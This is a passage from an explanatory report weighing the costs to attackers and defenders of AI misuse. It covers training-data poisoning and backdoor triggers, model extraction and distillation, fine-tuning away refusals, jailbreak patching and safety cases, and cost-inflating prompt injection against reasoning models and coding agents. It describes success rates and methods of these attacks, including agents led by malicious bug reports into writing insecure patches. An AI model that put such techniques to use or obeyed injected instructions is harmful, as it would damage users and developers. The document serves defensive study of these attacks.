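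### Sixty dollars for a share of the training data

Developers train large models on far more text and images from the web than anyone could check by hand. In a poisoning attack, someone plants material in this data to teach the model a harmful behaviour. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the cost of poisoning ten image datasets. The datasets' publishers had distributed lists of web addresses instead of the images, and some addresses were on lapsed domains that anyone could buy.

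Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two very large datasets by buying $60 worth of lapsed domains. In the smaller dataset, which has 400 million images, that is 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the data, depending on which dataset in the study they targeted. Older datasets were cheaper to poison because more of their domains had lapsed. Earlier experiments had succeeded by poisoning 0.01% of the data, but the attacker in those experiments controlled the captions as well as the images. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind.

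The fix was also cheap. A publisher can list a digital fingerprint of each image so that downloading software rejects any image that has changed. The dataset then loses some harmless images that were only resized or cropped. Six of the ten datasets adopted the fingerprints.

### Why a constant number of documents helps the attacker

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were designed to teach the models to write gibberish only when the prompt contained a certain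 trigger, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor.

One hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The table compares the 250 documents with an earlier assumption that the attacker controls 0.1% of the text. The 0.1% column uses the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Model's parameters | Training text | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents that sufficed | Their share of the text |
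|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

Because attackers need a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the dataset, their work stays the same as the dataset grows, while the developer has more text to check. Suppose a developer reads a random sample and would recognise a poisoned document on sight. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250, the sample has to cover about 1.2% of the documents, or roughly 140 million tokens for the small model and 3.1 billion for the large one. The ratio of the attacker's work to the developer's is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

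Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean data. They found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. In those tests, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

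The result has important limits. The team chose gibberish because it is a simple behaviour that is easy to measure during training, and more complex behaviours might take more documents. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading models.

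### What curation costs each side

An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often comments on public web pages would end up in a training dataset. The researchers simulated the comments on saved pages, so they posted nothing to the live web.

| Stage | Share that passes |
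|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based, language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, about 6,300 would be enough, so the filters add less work than the 190,000 figure suggests.

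Developers already run these filters to improve the quality of their data, so the protection adds almost no cost. However, the filters hardly distinguish poison from ordinary comments. They keep poison out mainly by discarding nearly every page with comments. Only 7.2% of pages with natural comments passed the last stage, not a significantly higher share than for poisoned pages.

A better filter would multiply the attacker's work by a fixed amount:

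documents to plant = 250 ÷ (1 − share of poison removed)

By this formula, a filter that caught 90% of poisoned documents would raise the number an attacker needs from 250 to 2,500, and one that caught 99% would raise it to 25,000. Either number would be a tiny share of a web-scale dataset, and the developer has to run the filter on the whole dataset.

A developer can also try to clean a model after training. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight cleaning methods to image classifiers trained on at most ten poisoned images. Seven of the methods lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the models. A developer who cleans every model as a precaution therefore loses accuracy even when no one has attacked.

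Ordinary chat training may undo some of the effect of poisoned data at no extra cost. Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one company over a rival and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After chat training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones under 15%. The advantage that Souly and colleagues found for attackers on large models could therefore shrink before the model is released. But the two studies tested different behaviours, and a hidden trigger may survive chat training better than an open preference.

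### Copying a model through its interface

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues made exact copies of simple models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, using between 650 and about 4,000 queries for each. Nobody has done this with a large language model, which has billions of parameters, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer.

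"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, learning the width of that layer cost under $200, and the paper estimates that copying all of it would cost under $2,000. The layer is a small part of the model and can't answer questions alone, so these sums are not the price of a working copy. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

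A competitor without the parameters can still collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to do it with theirs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. New accounts replaced banned ones, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per exchange, the collection would have cost about $800,000, far less than the cost of developing a leading model.

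OpenAI has made similar accusations. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an attempt, which began in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens. In a joint advisory, the agencies argue that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but neither had been released by then.

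Anthropic has since made copying more expensive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. That data is the model's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). To collect the same amount of reasoning, a copier would have to make 10 to 100 times as many requests, though a copier can also make do with less. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports Anthropic's finding that models trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding test, while those trained only on summaries of it scored 71.8%.

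These defences have drawbacks for Anthropic and its customers. 许's article reports that the company gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning copiers away, and that its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards, so both copiers and customers blocked by mistake pay for them. It has also stopped many customers from editing the context around the model's reasoning, though it acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses.

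The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, to make them less useful for copying. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing it.

### Removing refusals by further training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes a lot of work. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons of answers to make its Llama 2 chat models helpful and safe. Removing the refusals is much cheaper. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. The same year Simon Lermen and colleagues did the same to the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, for under $200. Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold information it already has, so an attacker only has to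 undo that training and doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

Later models had the same weakness. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning removed the safeguards of an open-weight DeepSeek model and of three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The closed models were vulnerable because their owners sold fine-tuning as a service. Those owners can inspect the training examples or withdraw the service, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what people do with a copy.

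Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure what the attacker gains. They call the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the safety gap. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, estimates that capability as

effective dangerous capability = score on a test of hazardous knowledge × share of harmful requests answered

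Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards hold the second factor to 5% and that removing them raises it to 95%. Capability then rises from 1.5% to 28.5% for a model that scores 30% on the test, and from 4% to 76% for one that scores 80%. Even if the price of removing refusals stayed the same, doing so would add more dangerous capability with each better model.

The attacker also pays only once to alter the model. They can then run it privately, without screening or account bans, and can publish it for others to use for free.

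### Making safeguards survive further training

Some developers of open-weight models have tried to make the safeguards hard to remove. In tamper-resistant training, as in adversarial training, the developer repeatedly simulates the attack, in this case fine-tuning, and adjusts the model so that the attack fails. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained this way kept its safeguards through thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-tested this method and another, and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, sometimes defeated them. Re-tests of image defences similarly showed that a defence often resisted only the attacks its inventors had tried.

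Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start. In the 2025 study Deep Ignorance, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1% and did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

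It is still a small amount of computing. Training takes about three times as many operations as reading the same text, so the attack used roughly

3 × 2 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second would finish in about nine hours, for under $30 at a hypothetical $3 an hour. The study stopped there, so restoring the knowledge would cost more than this by an unknown amount, and collecting so much specialist text probably costs more than the computing. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who couldn't find the information themselves. It is less suitable for preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

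### Open-weight and closed models compared

The widely available figure that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones appears in FAR.AI's written summary of the talk by Davies, but not in the transcript. Davies says only that AISI has seen "much, much less progress" where attackers can alter the weights. The figure may have come from a slide, but it is not usable as a measurement unless we know which models and attacks it compares.

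In May 2026, FAR.AI attacked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own interface, without touching the weights (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every harmful request made directly. Three attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, and the model lost almost none of its ability. The 15-minute attack was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged.

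That is close to the 10 minutes AISI needed, also with a public jailbreak, for the weaker of the two closed systems it tested, and far below the 7 hours it needed for the stronger one. DeepSeek could have screened requests to its own service, so this test mainly measures how much the company had invested in safeguards. Closed models can also be weak, as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

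In September 2026, Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, gave open-weight and closed models the same test. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results for 1,849 requests for help with hacking, sent to six models. The worst model, an open-weight one, gave usable offensive help 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. If all requests were equally difficult, an attacker would need about two attempts on the worst model, at least six on any of the closed ones, and more than a hundred on the best two.

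Two other tests provide less evidence about the gap. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, found all eight open-weight models it tested vulnerable, but it included no closed models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran standard public benchmarks and found that several open-weight models scored close to Claude Opus 4.8. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, although FAR.AI's attacks on that model almost never failed. Standard benchmarks reuse old attacks, so a high score shows only that a model resists those.

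None of these tests measured the cheapest attack on an open-weight model, which is to download it and train the refusals away. The company behind a closed model can patch a jailbreak, but nobody can recall weights once they are public, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. An attacker who chooses an open-weight model gives up some capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on hacking tasks, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

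## Whether defenders can deter attackers by raising their costs

An attacker who can't wait months for an open-weight model to catch up has to get past the safeguards on a closed one. AISI has managed this with every system it has tested, so a developer's realistic aim is to make the attack a bad bargain. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits goes ahead if

value of the help > cost of finding a break + cost of using it + (chance of being caught × penalty)

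Suppose, hypothetically, that a jailbroken model's help is worth $5,000 to an attacker. Finding a jailbreak costs $2,000, using it costs $500, and the attacker faces a 5% chance of a penalty they would pay $20,000 to avoid. The expected cost is $3,500, so the attack goes ahead. The developer could prevent it by doubling the cost of finding a jailbreak or by raising the chance of a penalty to 15%, since either change brings the expected cost to $5,500. Neither change would stop an attacker who values the help at $1 million.

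### Making jailbreaks expire

If a project needs a model's help for 90 days and the developer closes each jailbreak after 30 days, the attacker has to find three. AISI's expert needed seven hours to jailbreak the harder of the two systems it tested, and at that rate three jailbreaks would take 21 hours. If the developer closed each one after one day, the attacker would need 90 jailbreaks, which would take 630 hours. These figures assume that the developer notices every jailbreak and that each is as hard to find as the last.

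Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples a developer needs to block a whole type of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each of six types, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, and used these to retrain a classifier that screens prompts. Averaged over three target models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for modified versions. With the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the classifier also trained on the full set of imitations.

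The classifier's refusals of harmless requests barely increased, but the team had trained and tested it on harmless chats from the same collection. The team also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is difficult if an attacker uses one sparingly and tells nobody. Peng and colleagues add that patching works best against harms that take many exchanges. A patch comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

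Developers also learn about jailbreaks from outsiders, but the rules for reporting them can delay a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act on a report. A company may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a written record could help someone prove negligence in court. The 2024 experiment suggests that developers can quickly fix many known types of jailbreak. Google says that fixes take long-term work across several disciplines, which may be true of some.

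The confidentiality agreements attached to bounties also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so an attacker may be able to keep using the jailbreak there. Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 does allow such warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would alert every affected company at once and let researchers publish after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports about AI models to the center.

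### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

A jailbreak is worth less if it makes the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without having to grade weapon instructions. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked the answers against the correct ones. They define the tax as

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

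and count only the questions that the jailbroken model didn't refuse. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

One attack reduced accuracy on maths questions by as much as 92%, while other attacks barely reduced accuracy. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, at least among Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

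A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models did lose less of their performance when jailbroken. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the text, and the stronger models were better at reading it.

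The two studies used different models and attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues took most of their jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers, while the earlier study used published academic methods. Zhu and colleagues also asked each question in ten ways and reported the best score for each jailbreak. A real attacker has no answer key and couldn't tell which way was best, so 7.7% probably understates the loss in practice. The questions were multiple-choice, which hides some of the damage because a model that has lost track of the problem can still guess correctly.

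Attackers choose their jailbreak, so the smallest drop in model accuracy matters more than the average drop. AISI's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% and got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model. Jailbreaks that relied on elaborate disguises got 52% to 92% of the requests past it and reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An attacker without AISI's skills may therefore still have to accept much worse answers.

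The loss also seems greater on longer tasks. In a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Small errors may accumulate. If a jailbreak made each step of a ten-step task 7.7% less likely to succeed, the chance of completing all ten would fall by 55%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a leading model much less capable.

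### Bans, identity checks and puzzles

Searching for a jailbreak puts an attacker at more risk of a ban than using one, because most attempts fail and many failures trigger a classifier. If each flagged request has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, ten of them carry a risk of about 10% and 300 carry a risk of about 95%. But the easier an account is to replace, the less a ban deters the attacker. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying its models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with new ones replacing those that were banned.

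Identity checks make accounts harder to replace and can expose attackers to a police investigation rather than just the loss of an account. They also require honest users to hand over personal documents. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how much effort bans add for an attacker. One red team keeps its access while searching for jailbreaks, but has time added to its score whenever it would have lost an account. A second team works out how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity. The paper describes this test but doesn't carry it out.

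With tiered access, a company offers its strongest model, or one with fewer restrictions, only to organisations it has vetted. To use the model, an outsider then has to deceive the company or break into a vetted organisation. Legitimate users without the right credentials lose access too. Tiered access also achieves little if outsiders can build an equivalent model. In October 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could re-create specialised biology tools from limited information about them.

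To deter model copying, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tried making the user's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The computer tries strings of characters until a standard scrambling function turns one into a number that starts with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the company can check the solution in one step.

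The puzzles get harder as a user's queries reveal more about the model. To estimate how much a query reveals, the company trains many small models on separate parts of its data and measures how much their answers differ. The answers differ little for ordinary images and more for unfamiliar ones. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images.

| Who is querying | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
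|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 66% |
| Copier with photographs from another collection | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88% |
| Copier with computer-generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87% |
| Copier with the right kind of images | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 92% |

The attacker with photographs from another collection took 174 times as long. The attacker with the right kind of images needed hardly any extra time and made the best copy, because its queries looked like an ordinary user's. Collecting suitable images may be difficult, but a company copying a chatbot can easily write realistic questions.

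The 174-fold increase also amounts to little money. At a hypothetical 10 cents an hour for an ordinary processor, 24 hours of puzzles would cost $2.40. A copier with thousands of accounts could also keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately to prevent this, but they didn't test the idea or try the scheme on language models.

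### How known misusers behaved

Companies' threat reports describe some of the people these measures are meant to deter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a ransomware seller who apparently couldn't have written the software without the model's help and who charged $400 to $1,200 for it. That November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them, after giving the model a false purpose for the work. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that people misusing AI mostly added it to methods they already used, and that some used several companies' models.

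A modest rise in cost might have stopped the ransomware seller, but probably not the state-sponsored group. Some organisations also teach the necessary skills. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. In such a group, one capable instructor can save many novices from having to find jailbreaks themselves.

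The companies' reports cover only misusers who got caught. They leave out people who gave up after a few refusals and people who avoided detection. The reports therefore show that safeguards failed to deter some attackers, but not what share of attackers the safeguards deterred.

### Switching to an easier model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes attackers who, when one model refuses them, try others until they give up, attract attention or find a weak one. Deterrence therefore depends on the lowest cost of breaking any model good enough for the job. The table uses FAR.AI's estimates of $58 for the weakest model it tested and a rounded lower limit of $14,000 for the strongest two.

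| Change in safeguards | Strong model | Weak model | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14,000 | $58 | $58 |
| Strong model made ten times as expensive to break | $140,000 | $58 | $58 |
| Weak model made ten times as expensive to break | $14,000 | $580 | $580 |

If both models are good enough for the attacker's purpose, adding $126,000 to the cost of breaking the strong one doesn't change what the attacker pays, because the attacker can break the weak one instead. Making the weak one ten times as expensive to break adds $522 to what the attacker pays, and the company responsible for it could probably do this with methods its competitors already use.

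The calculation is different for an attacker who needs the stronger model. If the stronger model's help is worth $50,000 more to the attacker than the weaker model's, the attacker will pay $14,000 to break it but not $140,000. A leading company's safeguards deter these attackers as long as its model can do something valuable that the alternatives can't.

In hacking, the leading models do have such an advantage. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American government test from July 2026. Leading US models fully exploited software flaws in 20 of 41 tasks, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. However, the testers judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in, so an attacker targeting a small business may not need a stronger model.

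Switching to another model may also be harder for attackers in biology than in hacking. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's automated methods can still break Gemini and Grok in nearly every domain except biology. However, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists biological threats among those for which FAR.AI found jailbreaks in the leaderboard's two weakest models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave was until recently pessimistic about defending models against people trying to cause maximum harm, but he is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. Attackers could still turn to an open-weight model.

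### Buying time to prepare

The leading models' advantage is temporary. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the overall lag of open-weight models at less than a year, and AISI's latest estimate for hacking is four to seven months. Once an open-weight model catches up, it may also be cheaper to use. AISI calculated that one long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far and occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

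The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes an "adaptation buffer" between the point when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and the point when it becomes widely available. She argues that trying to withhold a fixed level of ability forever would require ever more intrusive controls, because reproducing it takes less and less computing. She says society should instead use the buffer to prepare, for example by securing power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. AISI makes a similar argument about hacking and calls the interval "preparation time".

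On this view, to be worth its cost, a safeguard only has to keep attackers from using the leading model until defenders are ready. Without it, attackers would get the new ability on the day of release, and defenders would have no head start.

Toner suggests lengthening the interval by delaying the open release of models with dangerous abilities and by forecasting those abilities earlier. Earlier forecasts are attractive because they restrict nobody's access. Toner also concedes that the interval may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, and a hospital that needs two years to replace its software gains little from a delay of four to seven months.

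### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Ten hours of expert work on a jailbreak is a small part of a serious weapons project, adding 1% to one that takes 1,000 hours. A novice could hire the expert for $2,000 at a hypothetical $200 an hour, well within the $30,000 upper limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a lone novice's budget. If 1,000 people shared a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, each would pay $14.

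Whether safeguards matter as little as these figures suggest depends on whether attackers pay once or repeatedly. Clymer and colleagues calculate this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to help attackers from those based on safeguards. Only the second kind is available for a model that could help them.

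In their method, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend evading safeguards for each additional answer. The developer adds this to the time that the project would take with an unguarded model:

time with safeguards = time without safeguards + time spent evading them

Experts estimate how long people would persist before giving up, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time. The yearly risk is then

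risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The table shows an example with invented figures. In it, safeguards make everything take three times as long, so 300 hours with safeguards achieves what 100 hours would without them.

| Hours before giving up | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance, unguarded assistant | Chance, guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
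| 100 | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 300 | 25 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 900 | 5 | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.10 | 2.95 | 0.50 |

The unguarded assistant adds 2.85 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.40, so the safeguards remove 86% of the added risk. Half of the remaining successes come from the five most persistent people.

If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak in ten hours and it keeps working, a 300-hour attempt achieves what 290 hours would with the unguarded model, and the safeguards lose nearly all their benefit. Frequent patching prevents this by making the attacker search again. The imaginary developer in the safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice, although this would give sellers a reason to produce more.

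Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because projects already under way still took time. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act soon enough. If an attack took only days, that response would come too late, and the researchers don't offer a solution for that case.

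The method is a self-described toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and several of its assumptions affect what it can show about deterrence. The number of attempts per year is fixed, so in the model safeguards can make people give up sooner but can't discourage them from starting. The model also counts only the time attackers spend, so it leaves out fear of prosecution except where the developer converts bans into extra hours.

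The method also measures added risk against a world without this assistant. If a rival model of similar ability is available for $58, that world is already dangerous, so a new assistant adds little risk even if its own safeguards are poor. Every company could make this argument by pointing to another company's model.

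## Whether attackers can wear defenders down by raising their costs

Attackers can also try to make a service or its defences too expensive to run. If a company spends 87 cents on each bogus request and the sender spends a fraction of a cent, the company might eventually cut back the service. The usual name for this is *denial of wallet*, a term from cloud computing that *Persistent Billable State* (2026) applies to AI agents. Unlike a jailbreaker, this attacker gets no useful answers, so the attack makes sense only for someone who benefits from the damage, such as a competitor or an extortionist.

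### Malicious bug reports

The clearest comparison of prices comes from automated program repair, in which an AI agent reads a bug report and writes a fix. Many software projects accept bug reports from strangers. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) had a language model write 51 malicious reports for isolated copies of five well-known Python projects. A repair agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted. Thirteen reports were designed only to waste computing resources and reviewers' time, and all 13 succeeded. The others were designed to make the software or its testing systems insecure.

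| Step | Average cost | Multiple of the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a malicious report | $0.000295 | 1 |
| Checking a report with the best filter | $0.00268 | 9 |
| Running the repair agent | $0.87 | 2,900 |

The 9-to-1 ratio hardly matters to a firm, because checking 10,000 malicious reports would cost only $27. The 2,900-to-1 ratio matters more, because running the agent on all 10,000 would cost $8,700, while the attacker would have spent about $3.

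The best filter caught 47% of the malicious reports, which would reduce the $8,700 to about $4,600. It saves an average of 41 cents per malicious report, so it pays for itself if at least one report in 150 is malicious, ignoring honest reports that it blocks by mistake. But it caught only 2 of the 13 reports designed purely to waste resources. If those were the only malicious reports, they would have to make up about one report in 50 for the filter to pay for itself.

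The attacker's figure includes the language model's fees but not the work of designing the system or setting up accounts, and the firm's figure excludes staff costs. A reviewer paid a hypothetical $60 an hour who spends five minutes on each patch would add $5 per patch, nearly six times the cost of the repair run. A firm's total bill and its reviewers' time are therefore more useful to track than either ratio.

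### Inputs that make a model work longer

Some attacks increase the computation a single request uses. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents inputs designed to make neural networks use as much energy and time as possible. These inputs raised the energy use of image and language models by a factor of 10 to 200. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), one input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

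Reasoning models are especially exposed to attacks that raise costs, because the amount of reasoning they do depends on the input. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) used a form of prompt injection, hiding puzzles in documents that a model reads while answering a user's question. Among the nine models they tested, the largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440, for OpenAI's o1 on easy questions about short passages. Its answers stayed correct, so a user would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The increase was so large mainly because the questions needed little reasoning to begin with. On murder mysteries that took several steps to solve, o1 went from 1,300 tokens to 7,710, a sixfold increase.

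Coding agents were vulnerable too. Kumar and colleagues planted puzzles in instruction files that the agents read, which increased the amount of reasoning 2.8-fold for Claude Code, 4.3-fold for OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold for OpenCode, an open-source agent running Kimi K2.6. The agents' programs still passed all their tests.

Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710 reasoning tokens per question and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900. At the study's listed price of $50 per million tokens, Fable 5's reasoning cost about 20 cents per question.

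In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who send the wasteful requests themselves. They trained a model to write short puzzles that draw long responses, and tried them on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The responses averaged 18,759 tokens, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. But they were only 1.6 times as long as the responses to mathematics competition problems, which averaged 11,926 tokens and which an honest user might well send.

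Agents can waste far more, because they may call a tool many times in one task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models with a malicious outside tool that led agents into long chains of calls but was designed to let them finish the task. The cost per query rose by a factor of as much as 658.

### Who pays for the wasted computing

Customers billed by the token pay for any wasteful requests they send, so the attack imposes costs only when someone other than the attacker pays. The first four examples below use invented figures, with each request producing 20,000 tokens that the AI company produces for 10 cents and sells for 20. The last example uses Kumar and colleagues' results for GPT-5, whose use of reasoning tokens rose from 150 to 2,940, at $10 per million tokens.

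| Arrangement | Example | Sender pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
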